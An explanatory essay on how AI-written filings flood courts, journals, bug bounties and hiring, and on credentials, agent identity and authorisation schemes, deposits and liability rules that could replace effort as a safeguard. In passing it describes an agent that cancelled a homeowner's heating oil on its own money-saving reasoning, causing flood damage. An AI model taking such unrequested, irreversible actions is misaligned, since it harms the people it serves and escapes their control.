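If a complaint takes ten hours to write and is worth $100 to the person filing it, only people who value their free time at less than $10 an hour will file one. If 20 out of 1,000 people with a grievance do so, the office needs 20 hours to review their complaints. Once AI cuts the writing time to ten minutes, anyone who values an hour at less than $600 has a reason to complain. The office might then receive nearly 1,000 complaints, which would take one official about 25 weeks to review, even if they were no worse or less honest than before.

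Effort can also signal quality or sincerity. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an act that takes effort or money can reveal something about people if it is worthwhile for only some of them. Suppose a complaint takes ten hours to write and everyone values an hour at $20, so writing one costs $200. Someone with a strong complaint worth $300 to them will write it, but someone with a weak one worth $50 won't. An official who receives a complaint can therefore assume it is strong. When writing costs about $3, both people complain, and the official has to read carefully to tell which complaint is strong.

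When submissions take effort, an institution receives fewer of them and can learn more from each one. It can lose one of these benefits and keep the other. If strong and weak complaints increase by the same proportion, a complaints office has more work, but each complaint is as credible as before. An employer may receive the same number of cover letters as last year but learn much less from them.

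### Lawsuits without lawyers

US federal courts provide the best evidence so far. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for roughly 11% of cases for about two decades, but their share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The number of cases involving them rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 that year, while the number of cases with lawyers barely changed.

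The growth came from types of case in which writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure disputes. There was almost no growth in patent cases, which need sustained expertise. The average self-represented case also had more docket entries (the court's record of filings, orders and hearings) in its first 180 days, rising from 16.9 to 23.3 by mid-2025. Together with the larger number of cases, this raised the total number of these entries per court by 158%. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases handled by lawyers.

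Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included lawyers' complaints, so 18% isn't the rate among people representing themselves.

Shah and Levy acknowledge that their study is descriptive. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group without AI. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), quoted in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, argues that nobody has shown that AI is causing lawsuits people wouldn't otherwise have brought. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests two other causes. One is rising household debt, since people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. The other is that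 federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves.

Debt seems unlikely to be the main cause. It would mostly lead to more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Weaker enforcement is harder to rule out, because it would lead to more self-represented plaintiffs and their largest rise came in 2025, but it can't explain the increases in 2023 and 2024.

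AI detectors can also be unreliable. In Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. Shah and Levy had only one false alarm in 800 older complaints, which is reassuring. The Stanford researchers calibrated their method on court filings known to contain cases invented by AI, and found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. State courts like Santa Clara's hear over 90% of American civil cases, so the federal figures may understate the change.

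Federal courts have not visibly slowed down. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic. But in October 2026 Susan Griffin, a Canadian appeal judge, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

### Are the new cases weaker?

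Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases ended. Of the cases resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI spread and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, June 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It flagged complaints as probably written with AI if they had unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words that chatbots favour. Flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of unflagged ones, and more of the flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered.

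Both findings can be right, because the two studies made different comparisons. Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after AI became widespread, and most of the later complaints may have involved little AI. Cohen-Sasson compared flagged and unflagged complaints from the same period, in two broad types of case, and left out complaints written on court forms. Flagged complaints were only about 17.5% of the finished cases in that comparison, so if judges dismissed them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by just 1.3 points. Both findings are provisional because many recent cases haven't finished.

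It isn't clear why the flagged complaints did worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the work of drafting used to be a "friction filter" that discouraged people with weak cases, and that chatbots may encourage them by agreeing with them. If so, effort was a signal of a case's strength, and courts have lost it. But AI may also have spoiled some good cases by producing legal language instead of the facts a judge needs. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI. The court threw out her case, although the lawyer thought she would have recovered something if she had been represented.

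### People the old barrier kept out

Requiring effort also stops people with good claims. The NCSC gives the example of a homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for a bathroom he never worked on. She may not be able to afford a lawyer for a claim of that size, but a chatbot can draft a decent petition for her.

Nan Zhong contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son, and none would take the case. He and his son wrote the complaints with AI, and in one case they have partly defeated a motion to dismiss. Among the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged for AI use, 79% came from people with no earlier case in the sample, compared with 70% of the others. AI therefore doesn't seem to be mainly a tool for people who sue often.

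More people succeed when more of them file, even if the success rate stays the same. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some defendants may have paid just to end a weak case, but this is unlikely to explain all the extra settlements.

Effort was also a poor test of merit. Spending ten hours on a draft is easier for a retired person than for a parent with two jobs, regardless of whose claim is stronger. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* adds that rich people could always pay someone to write for them. The United States ranked 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice in the World Justice Project's 2025 index, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. *How courts are coping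 with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that many people who file without a lawyer can't afford one, and others have cases too weak or too small to interest one.

### Stories, journal articles and bug reports

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had this problem two years before the courts did. In February 2023 it received about five times its usual number of submissions, many of them written by AI, and stopped accepting stories. The magazine paid 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story earned $600 if accepted. Few people would write a story for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $600, but with a chatbot, trying might take only a minute. *Clarkesworld* later reopened with its own unpublished method for separating human stories from the rest.

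Academic journals are also receiving more submissions, though the cause is less certain. Dahl, the general manager of ScholarOne, which many journals use to receive articles, reports that submissions in early 2026 were 33% higher than a year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 articles a quarter, and 20% at the largest journals. Small journals often rely on part-time editors, so they are the least able to handle a surge. In 2025, editors across the platform rejected 2.49 articles without peer review for every one they accepted, up from 1.69 in 2022. Dahl acknowledges that the submission figures would also fit honest growth in research.

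Dahl thinks effort also once served as an ethical checkpoint. A researcher who wanted a fake paper had to find a seller and pay, knowing this was wrong, but someone who lets AI draft an article can tell themselves it only helped with the writing.

The volume of reports can remain a problem for software projects even after the quality of the reports recovers. Many projects run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders who find security flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data. In the early years of its bounty, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the figure was below 5%, and Stenberg's small team still had to investigate the false reports. He ended the payments in January 2026. By April, he said, most of the worthless reports had disappeared, but people were using AI to find so many real bugs that he spent hours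 on them every day.

### Job applications

Cover letters mattered to employers mainly as a signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short projects and send a written proposal. They measured how closely each proposal matched the job and how long the applicant had spent on it. Before chatbots, a proposal that matched the job one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. The signal was useful because applicants who made that effort were more likely to finish the job.

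After chatbots spread, employers became much less willing to pay for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted who would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that matched the job post most closely tended to come from people who had spent less time on them.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% because applicants could compete only on price and reputation. Employers lost almost nothing, since the lower wages made up for the weaker hires. They would therefore have little financial reason to make proposals informative again, even though good workers were worse off.

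*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), another study of Freelancer.com, found that the link between tailored letters and replies from employers weakened by 52% after the site introduced its AI tool. Employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories instead. That is reasonable for each employer but probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Work history may also be a poor substitute for letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible characteristics such as an applicant's reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

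### When effort protects the institution's money

Some companies earn money because a task is tedious. The economists Einav, Klopack and Mahoney studied what subscribers did when their payment cards were replaced. Many cancelled at that point because they had to decide whether to continue. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

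Sellers can add to this inertia. The FTC alleged that cancelling Amazon Prime online took six clicks over four pages, and that Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC had also written a rule requiring companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a court struck it down in July 2025 because of a procedural mistake. An agent that clicked through every page could give customers much of the ease the rule was meant to provide, if the company allowed the agent to use its site.

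Health insurers also benefit when patients don't appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, and insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate would fall if everyone did. Even a much lower rate would mean insurers were keeping large sums they owed.

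Governments can gain, without meaning to, when people fail to claim money they are owed. In March 2025 the US tax agency estimated that 1.1 million people had yet to claim refunds for 2021 worth more than $1 billion. People who missed the deadline that April generally lost the money to the Treasury.

In debt cases, the effort of responding to a lawsuit benefits the party that sued. Many people sued over debts or rent never respond and lose automatically, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). An AI system that helped them respond would make more work for the courts, but it would also let judges examine whether the defendants owed the money. Creditors can also use AI to file more lawsuits.

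Institutions have a better case for keeping friction that protects a reviewer's time than friction that lets them keep money that belongs to someone else. But if removing the second kind led every customer to cancel promptly and every patient to appeal, companies would probably raise their prices, and people who had always cancelled on time would pay more.

### Whom does each response exclude?

Institutions that can't keep up with demand can reduce it in several ways. Each turns away some people with good claims, though not always the same people who used to give up because of the effort required.

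| Response | Who can still take part | Who is likely to lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Anyone who can pay, including people with weak claims worth more than the fee | People with little money, unless the institution waives it |
| Cap per person | Everyone, up to the limit | People with several good submissions |
| Closure to strangers | People the institution already knows | Newcomers |
| Ending a reward | People who would contribute anyway | People who need the money |
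| Screening for AI writing | People whose writing looks human to the software | Honest people it misjudges, and people who need help writing |
| Screening for merit by AI | People whose submissions resemble past successes | People with unusual but good submissions |

Unlike effort, a fee gives the institution money to pay reviewers. In the opening example, the 20 complainants spent 200 hours writing, which raised no money for review. But a fee that covered the official's hour, say $30, wouldn't deter many people from sending a complaint worth $100. Federal courts already charge $405 to file a case and waive the fee for people who can't afford it. As the number of self-represented plaintiffs grew, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, according to Cohen-Sasson. On those figures, the number who paid in full rose by about 72%, so the fee evidently didn't deter them.

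A generous cap on submissions affects few honest people. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited researchers to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency can enforce this limit because it knows who its applicants are. An office that accepts complaints from any email address would struggle to enforce a cap, as ticket sellers do, because one person can use many addresses. Organisers of fake mass comments could also evade a cap.

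When *Clarkesworld* closed submissions, it shut out every writer. Schneier on Security predicts that magazines that want only human work will eventually have to limit submissions to authors they trust, which would be hard on unpublished writers. Screening for AI writing avoids this problem only if the software is accurate, and Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English speakers. Zhong, who learned English as a second language, is one of the people AI has helped most. A court that rejected AI-written complaints would have turned him away even if its detector were perfectly accurate.

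Institutions can also make each submission quicker to review without excluding anyone. When a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed one self-represented case, he objected that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". A page limit would deal with that, and a standard form would help officials find the facts. If the office in the example used both to cut its review from an hour to ten minutes, 1,000 complaints would take 167 hours instead of 1,000. That is still eight times the work it had when complaining was difficult.

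## What could replace the missing human?

A complaints office could limit each person to one complaint, without learning anyone's name, if it had proof that each complaint came from a different person. Cryptographers have worked on such proofs since the 1980s, and browser makers are now developing a version. The proofs would show only that people are distinct, so replacing their attention, effort or fear of punishment takes other tools.

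### Proving that each user is a different person

A *personhood credential* would let someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires such a system to limit each person to one credential per issuer and to prevent anyone from tracing where that person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

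Suppose a state government issues credentials to taxpayers. A woman enrols with her tax number, and her phone stores the credential. When she joins an online forum, her phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows the credential is valid without disclosing it. The forum also receives a pseudonym that her credential produces for that forum alone. If she tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. It can also keep her out after a ban without knowing her name.

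The design relied on AI in 2024 being unable to pass for a person offline or break advanced cryptography. Enrolment therefore has to involve the physical world at some point, through a visit to an office or a document that once required one. The cryptographic assumption will need rechecking as AI gets better at mathematics.

A single worldwide issuer would count people most accurately, but it would also have power over everyone's access to websites. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. With five issuers, one buyer could use five credentials to get twenty tickets to a concert with a limit of four. That is still far fewer than the 1,530 tickets that one group of brokers allegedly bought for a single show.

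### Iris scans, subscriptions and government wallets

World, the largest system of this kind in 2024, scans people's irises with its own device, and enrolled users can then send websites a zero-knowledge proof. World says it has verified about 18 million people (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*). It is hard to obtain different irises to enroll again, but nobody can replace their own if the system mishandles the data. Some governments have restricted World's data collection, though a few later lifted the restrictions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company that developed World. Adler and two co-authors also worked at OpenAI, but they write that their paper doesn't endorse World.

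Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that a website can stop bulk abuse without knowing that a visitor is human, as long as the visitor can't get around the site's rate limit. Its proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), ties the limit to something hard to acquire in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.

In PACT, a business that already knows the user acts as an *anchor*. For example, her VPN provider gives her browser a batch of anonymous endorsements. When she visits a new site, the browser exchanges one for a credential from the *moderator*, which sets the site's limits and is often the site itself. The moderator learns that an anchor it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one. The credential contains a hidden balance, which the site can raise after good behaviour and lower after abuse without seeing the amount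 or linking one visit to the next. Visitors without endorsements get a CAPTCHA or a login page, as they do today.

An agent can carry its user's credentials, so that the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Or the agent's operator can act as an anchor and vouch for its own agents. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID already lets a site limit individual users without seeing their names, but only after they log in. PACT would also cover visitors with no account.

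Cloudflare is developing a protocol called PACT with Mozilla and others to replace CAPTCHAs, and the group plans to submit it for standardisation (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). Mozilla presents PACT as an alternative to checks on a visitor's device. It accepts that the device check Apple introduced in 2022 has shown that rate limits are useful to websites, but objects that such checks could make access to the web depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. Mozilla's own browser could suffer if sites admitted only approved software, but the objection still seems fair.

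PACT endorsements don't show how many people there are, because one person with five subscriptions could collect endorsements from all five. The moderator can't tell which anchor vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every newcomer the same starting balance. Mozilla expects the weakest anchor to determine that balance. Porcelli adds that an anchor costs an attacker no more than it costs an ordinary user.

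The Clear Human Web, which Porcelli last revised on 31 October 2026, would use government identity records instead. By December 2026, EU countries must offer residents a free digital identity wallet containing a record that is unique within the country. In this scheme, the wallet proves to an issuer that it holds such a record, without sending the owner's name. The issuer then signs a fixed number of tokens "blind", meaning it can't see them or recognise them later. The user's browser spends one token at each site. The site checks the signature against the issuer's public key and rejects any token it has already received.

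If a site accepts several issuers, this formula gives the largest number of visitors that one person can appear to be in a given period:

maximum visitors = tokens from issuer 1 + tokens from issuer 2 + …

If two issuers each give a person 20 tokens a month, that person's agent could make 40 visits. If a visit lasts an hour and the site permits 30 pages a minute, the agent could read 72,000 pages a month. The site therefore has to restrict what each visit allows, in addition to the limit on tokens.

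Porcelli acknowledges that even this limit doesn't hold yet. The wallets let a user create several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and each pseudonym gets its own tokens. The proposal is the work of one independent researcher, and its identity checks can't start until the wallets are available and an issuer has registered with the authorities.

### When the owner lends or sells the credential

All these credentials show that a person enrolled, not that she is at the keyboard now. Porcelli accepts this and lets a program use its owner's tokens. This works for a rate limit, because the program uses up its owner's share, but it doesn't help a bank that wants to know whether she has read a warning.

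Owners can also sell their credentials. Idena, an earlier system, made everyone take a test at the same time so that nobody could take it twice. Porcelli cites research which found that 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts by May 2022. In most of the hidden groups behind these accounts, the organisers at best paid people for access. Each account may have had a real person behind it, but the number of accounts still overstated how many people were making decisions. Buyers of human CAPTCHA solutions had found the same weakness years earlier.

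Adler and colleagues recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove they still control them. A strict limit also discourages people who want to use the site from selling, because they would give up their own access. It doesn't deter someone with no interest in a concert, who loses nothing by renting out her right to buy tickets.

The systems would also exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. Porcelli's version leaves out people without a wallet, including residents of non-EU countries and anyone without a suitable device. Sites would exclude fewer people if they offered credentials as an alternative to other checks instead of requiring them.

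Privacy is incomplete too. A token may hide someone's name, but the site still receives her internet address unless she uses a service such as Tor. Issuers have power even when they can't see what people read. A government could refuse credentials to dissidents, or revoke someone's identity record so that he can't get more tokens. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. And if a site bans someone by mistake, her credential could stop her from opening a new account.

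### Recording what an agent may do

Delegation tokens deal with authority rather than distinctness. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that can, for example, let a calendar service read someone's airline bookings. It uses three signed tokens. The first identifies the user and the second describes the agent. The third, which the user signs, links the other two and states what the agent may do and when its permission expires. A website checks the tokens before it lets the agent act.

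The homeowner whose agent cancelled her heating oil could have signed a token that excluded her oil account. The oil company's software would then have refused the cancellation, regardless of the agent's reasoning about saving money. But delegating this way would have required her to think of the danger when she instructed the agent, before leaving home, rather than at the time of the cancellation.

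South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit such as "no access to the oil account", but a task limit such as "save money sensibly" needs interpretation. They consider instructions in everyday language too unreliable to use alone, so they suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into exact rules, which the user then checks.

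This brings back approval fatigue, which South and colleagues recognise as a danger. Reviewing one set of rules may still work better than answering a hundred prompts, since Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single commands. Reviewers can only catch mistakes they understand, so the rules have to be readable.

A permission can also become unsafe as work proceeds. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing both could leak the file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 review, describes one design that records earlier actions and blocks forbidden combinations. Other designs prevent an agent from giving another agent more authority than it has itself.

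Agents that share a budget raise a similar problem. If several check the balance at the same moment, each might find enough left and spend it, and together they could overspend. The system in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves part of the budget before it approves a transaction, so ten agents with $1,000 each couldn't together exceed a $5,000 limit. Signed payment mandates record what a buyer wants, but enforcing a shared limit also requires a running total of spending.

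### Giving agents names they can't easily fake

To check an agent's permission, a website first has to identify the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, such as one chat session. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance history. The model's name isn't enough, because an attacker may have hijacked one session while thousands of other sessions of the same model work normally.

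The identifier could link to safety tests, past incidents and the company that runs the agent, with private details visible only to authorities. Someone might forge an identifier or attach a trustworthy agent's identifier to their own program, so each identifier needs a digital signature and a reliable link to the agent's messages. Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials, mainly for high-stakes uses such as financial transactions. They thought that services should still admit agents without identifiers.

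Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is a narrower version of this idea. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains how it works. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the address, so the site can fetch the public key and check the signature. Another program can't simply make up the signature, as it could a user-agent string.

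A valid signature shows only that somebody with a key published at that address signed part of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a customer authorised the visit. An operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. If the signature covers only the name of the site, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and lets agents sign more of the request.

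Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents whose developers want sites to recognise them. A developer who expects a shop to block its agent, as Amazon tried to block Perplexity's, may not want that. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that would let sites admit wanted agents and limit their requests without tying each request to a particular sender. This would make it harder for a site to single out a competitor's agent, so developers might have less reason to avoid the system.

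### Standards and adoption in 2026

Cloudflare already checks Web Bot Auth signatures, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The same post gives 30 April 2026 as the IETF group's target for submitting its main specifications, but the protocol was still a draft in September. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, two companies with a lot of influence over web traffic. The companies' support could speed up adoption, but it could also let them shape the rules to suit themselves.

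The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). That month it published a draft paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and asked what new problems agents create and which standards organisations already use. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In November NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate the technology.

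McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and the identity company iProov are among those developing ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. There is still little evidence of how well any of this works. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would be practical at scale. Many of the 2026 documents are still drafts or plans.

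### Charging for each attempt

An institution that used to rely on effort to deter abuse could charge a fee instead. Some websites have introduced subscriptions partly to make large numbers of fake accounts expensive. Adler and colleagues object that fees are hardest on people with low incomes and don't stop the most profitable abuse. A $5 charge per account might end a scheme to collect $1 survey payments, but it would do little to deter a ticket broker who expects to make $200 on each seat.

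A refundable deposit can be fairer than a fee, because honest users usually get it back. The expected cost is:

probability of losing the deposit × size of the deposit

A refundable deposit could replace the signal that ten hours of writing once gave. Suppose the complaints office asks for $60 and keeps the money if officials judge a complaint baseless. If they wrongly keep 5% of the deposits on strong complaints, a strong complaint costs $3 on average. If they keep 90% of those on weak ones, a weak complaint costs $54 on average, which is enough to deter someone who values it at $50.

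A refundable deposit doesn't work for everyone, because someone without $60 to spare can't complain, even if she is sure to get the money back. The office could waive the deposit for people on low incomes, but it would then need to check their incomes and make sure that one person didn't claim a thousand waivers. An office that keeps lost deposits has a financial reason to reject complaints, so the money should probably go elsewhere.

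A *computational puzzle* makes the sender's computer do the work. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this in 1992 as a way to discourage junk email. In one common type, the computer has to find a number that, combined with the message and put through a hash function, gives a result starting with d binary zeros:

average number of attempts = 2^d

With d = 20, that is about a million attempts, and each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. The sender needs no account, identity document or bank card, which makes puzzles better for privacy than most alternatives.

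But puzzles require computing power, which agents often have plenty of. Someone with an old phone might wait a minute for a puzzle that a program in a data centre solves almost at once. In 2004 the security researchers Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton concluded that puzzles hard enough to stop spammers would also block many legitimate senders. Requiring people's time was never perfectly fair either, but everyone has 24 hours in a day, while money and computing power are less evenly distributed.

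### Finding someone who can pay

Replacing the fear of punishment means connecting an agent to someone with something to lose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to car registration. Passers-by can't identify a car's owner from its number plate, but the authorities can. Similarly, a trusted organisation could hold the identity of an agent's principal and disclose it only when needed, for instance for a lawsuit.

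A register of AI agents would be harder to enforce than a register of cars. Police can see that a car has no plate, but an unregistered agent may look like an ordinary browser. Someone running an AI model on their own computer could also ignore the register. Registration would therefore work best where an institution can refuse unregistered agents, as a bank or a stock exchange can.

Anonymous credentials make this kind of accountability harder. They let a website ban whoever is behind an agent, which may be enough for a forum but not for a neighbour with $40,000 of flood damage. Adler and colleagues note that a victim who wants to sue needs to identify the principal, which a personhood credential alone doesn't allow.

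Even a known principal may not have $40,000. Chan and colleagues mention insurers as one kind of company that could take responsibility for some of an agent's actions. An insurer might lower the premium of the budgeting service in the flood example for making its agent ask before cancelling heating fuel, which would give the service a reason to take the $1,000 precaution. But liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is legally responsible. If the court found that nobody had been careless, the neighbour would still get nothing unless the law imposed strict liability or required insurance that paid regardless of fault. Insurers also need records of past accidents to set a sensible price, and few exist for agents.

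A bond is money, or a guarantee from another company, that a business provides before it starts operating. It can pay victims even if the business has disappeared, but only up to its limit. A $10,000 bond would leave the neighbour $30,000 short, but a bond large enough to cover every plausible accident might keep small companies out of the market.

The law could also require a named person to answer for each agent or group of agents. Chan and colleagues suggest this for a company run mostly by agents, so that people who deal with it know somebody is accountable. The requirement works only if the person has enough information and authority to stop the agents; otherwise the job could become another form of robo-signing.

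### Should the safeguard need a human at all?

Some of these repairs are meant to prove that a human is present, or at least behind the agent. The rest change the safeguard so that it works whether a human or an agent is acting, as automatic halts did for share trading.

The choice should depend on what the safeguard is for. An opinion poll has to count people, because its purpose is to find out what they think, but a site can protect its server without counting anyone. Many mechanisms have more than one purpose and may need both strategies.

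| Mechanism | Better strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a server | Make the human unnecessary | A limit on total requests |
| Ticket limits and polls | Prove that people are distinct | One credential per person |
| Prompts before reversible actions | Make the human unnecessary | A period in which the user can undo the action |
| Prompts before irreversible actions | Prove that the right person is present | A fingerprint check, with a plain description of the result |
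| Routine purchases | Make the human unnecessary at checkout | Spending limits set in advance |
| Wills | Prove that a human is present | Witnesses who watch the signing |
| Trading safeguards | Make the human unnecessary in the moment | Automatic limits and halts |
| Compensation for accidents | Prove who is responsible | Registration, backed by insurance |

Making the human unnecessary is usually easier for users, who don't have to show identity documents or prove anything about themselves. But a spending limit can block an urgent purchase, and some actions can't be undone. Somebody also has to choose the limits, and a bad choice affects every transaction until someone corrects it.

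Requiring proof that a visitor is human is tempting because a website could add the check without redesigning anything else. If many sites did so, people might need a credential just to read a recipe, and those without one would lose access to pages where counting readers was never necessary.
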